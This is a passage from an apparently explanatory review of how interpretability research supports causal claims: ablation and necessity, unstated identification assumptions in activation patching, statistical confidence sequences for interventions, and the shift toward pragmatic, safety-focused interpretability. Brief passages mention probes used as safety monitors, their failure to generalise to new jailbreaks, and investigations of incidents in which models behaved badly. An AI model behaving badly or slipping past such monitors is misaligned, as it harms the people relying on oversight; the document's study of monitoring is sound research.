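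A gap between a claim and its evidence also doesn't make the finding wrong. One of the papers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was coded as too strong a claim for its methods, but several other groups have replicated the paper's results. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

### Necessity on a single prompt

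Under the coding, a paper that ablates a component and then calls it necessary has a gap of one. Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim, because it means that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without the component. They evaluate such claims with the three steps from the lending example (infer, change, recompute), and in their view patching performs only the second.

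But for a deterministic network, a rerun with the activation changed is enough. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations from "The Colosseum is in", the researcher overwrites layer 5 with those activations and lets the network compute the rest. The researcher doesn't have to infer anything, because the only background variable is the prompt, which is already known.

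Joshi and colleagues write the condition for necessity as

output on x₀ with the component set to 0 ≠ ordinary output on x₀

and this is exactly what an ablation on the prompt x₀ tests.

If a model chooses its words at random, the researcher also has to save the random draw along with the prompt. Suppose a model draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses if the number is below its probability of refusing. The probability was 0.3 and the draw was 0.45, so it complied. If an intervention raises the probability to 0.6, the model would have refused on the same draw. With a fresh draw it would refuse only 60% of the time, so a rerun might not show what would have happened in the original case.

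Joshi and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask researchers to specify what stays fixed. "Without the component" could mean setting it to zero or to its mean, and later layers may or may not be free to compensate. Their complaint also applies to any paper that reports only an average effect and then calls the component necessary on every prompt. But researchers can fix this by reporting the rerun results for each prompt, which they usually already have from calculating the average.

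### Unstated assumptions

An identification assumption is something that must be true for the measured evidence to determine the estimand. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching:

- Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the causal property that the claim is about.

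Suppose the researcher in the refusal example claims to have found what makes the model refuse. Completeness fails if another part of the network can also produce refusals. Exclusivity fails if the replacement activates a component that is inactive on ordinary requests, like the planted pathways described earlier. Metric sufficiency fails if the researcher counts every answer that starts with an apology as a refusal, but the model sometimes apologises and then helps.

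A narrower claim depends on fewer assumptions. To say that the replacement raises refusal by 20 points on these requests, a researcher needs a sound way to count refusals but doesn't need to rule out other circuits. A researcher who can't defend an assumption can often make a weaker claim that doesn't depend on it.

In an audit published in May 2026, Lin and Liu first selected ten papers to cover several kinds of method, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. None directly tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, and three included a partial sensitivity analysis.

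The coder also checked whether papers used validation scores in place of an argument. For example, a paper might report that its circuit reproduces most of the network's behaviour and treat this as proof that the network uses the circuit, without saying what else would have to be true. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three did it partly. The other two mainly aimed to expose failures of such methods.

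Two people then independently coded a larger sample of 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. Lin and Liu describe this as the robust result. But the coders had only the abstract and details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text, and their result is very weak evidence that the papers lack one. The evidence that such sections are missing comes from the ten papers, which are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how common the problem is.

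The coders also disagreed often. They gave the same code for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the rule was vague or that an abstract is too short to judge from.

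Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. Number the assumptions in the main text.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth item is the hardest to fake. For exclusivity, the refusal researcher could report how much of the 20-point effect remains when the later layers stay within their natural ranges.

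### Confidence intervals for interventions

Even a well-defined estimand has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. Asiaee's method, published in July 2026, writes the claim as an average score:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For refusal, each trial would draw a request and replacement activations, run the model with both, and score 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't.

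If the researcher fixes the number of independent trials n in advance, the chance that the sample average misses θ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the allowed error rate δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a half-width of 0.02 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.02. The numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0008, so the researcher needs 4,612 trials. If the model then refuses in 80% of them, the interval runs from 78% to 82%. Halving its width would take four times as many trials.

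Searching for the best component requires more trials because some components will look good by luck. A simple correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of components. With this correction, keeping the same half-width for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 10,824 trials per head.

Stopping when the result looks favourable invalidates an interval of this kind, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version allows an error rate of 6δ/(π²n²) at trial n. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these rates add up to δ over all possible trials. This protection requires many trials. The half-width is 0.048 after 4,612 trials and takes about 31,100 to reach 0.02.

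A second version needs far fewer trials when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the scores will be higher or lower than m. After each trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the trial. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so the researcher can reject any m for which that happens. Suppose every score is 1 and the gambler tests m = 0.9 with λ = 0.5. The money grows by 5% per trial and passes £20 after 62 trials. The simpler sequence would need 889 trials to exclude 0.9.

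Asiaee applied both versions to the name task in GPT-2 small, restoring groups of heads from the clean prompt and measuring the recovery. These are the numbers of trials that the betting version needed to show that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Trials for 0.90 | Trials for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
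| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler sequence, the 13-head circuit took 1,875 trials to reach 0.90 and hadn't reached 0.95 after 2,000. After 2,000 trials, the half-widths were about 0.070 for the simpler sequence and 0.005 for betting.

The recoveries in the table are averages of clipped scores. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counted any recovery above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. If two prompts had recoveries of 1.5 and 0.5, their ordinary average would be 1, but their clipped average would be 0.75. Clipping can therefore hide that a patch overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

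Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and the method allows this if they reweight the results. Suppose the stated distribution contains 90% easy replacements, which always score 1, and 10% hard ones, which always score 0. The true average is 0.9. If the researcher samples the two kinds equally often, the raw average is 0.5. Multiplying the easy scores by 0.9/0.5 and the hard ones by 0.1/0.5 brings the average back to 0.9. In Asiaee's experiments, sampling this way was more useful for finding failures than for confirming high scores. In one case it raised the number of trials from 64 to 131.

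A narrow interval applies only to the distributions in the claim. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version kept half of a layer's 512 units. Its fidelity was 0.990 when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50%. An interval also doesn't test the assumptions that Lin and Liu list. More trials on the name task would make the estimated recovery from restoring three heads more precise, but wouldn't show whether the model normally relies on those heads alone. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

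### Usefulness as the standard

Some leading research teams now put less weight on complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing new methods only when those fail.

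Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models have behaved badly.

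The pragmatic approach still raises causal questions, as the second reason shows. An investigator who wants to know what drove a model's decision is asking about a cause, even if a partial answer is enough. But a monitor that warns of harmful requests only has to predict well, so a probe may be enough.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Several internal explanations may account equally well for success on the proxy but predict different results elsewhere. For example, the probe that learned "weapons" instead of "refusal" would pass a test full of requests about weapons but miss a request for help with fraud. They cite studies in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge stopped working on rephrased questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,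 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

A comment on the essay by Nanda and colleagues objects that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. This is a fair argument for funding some ambitious work, but it gives no way to tell which projects will succeed.

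The reply about generalisation is right that a good score on one proxy is weak evidence about other conditions. But a team can often address this by testing the probe on fraud, other languages and new jailbreaks, without first explaining how the model refuses. A causal explanation is more valuable when nobody can collect the relevant test cases beforehand, though it too may fail to generalise. In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, applied papers had the smallest share of overstated claims. One of the two papers they gave as examples of careful wording was about probes for monitoring, and it reported both that the probes might be promising and that they failed to generalise.
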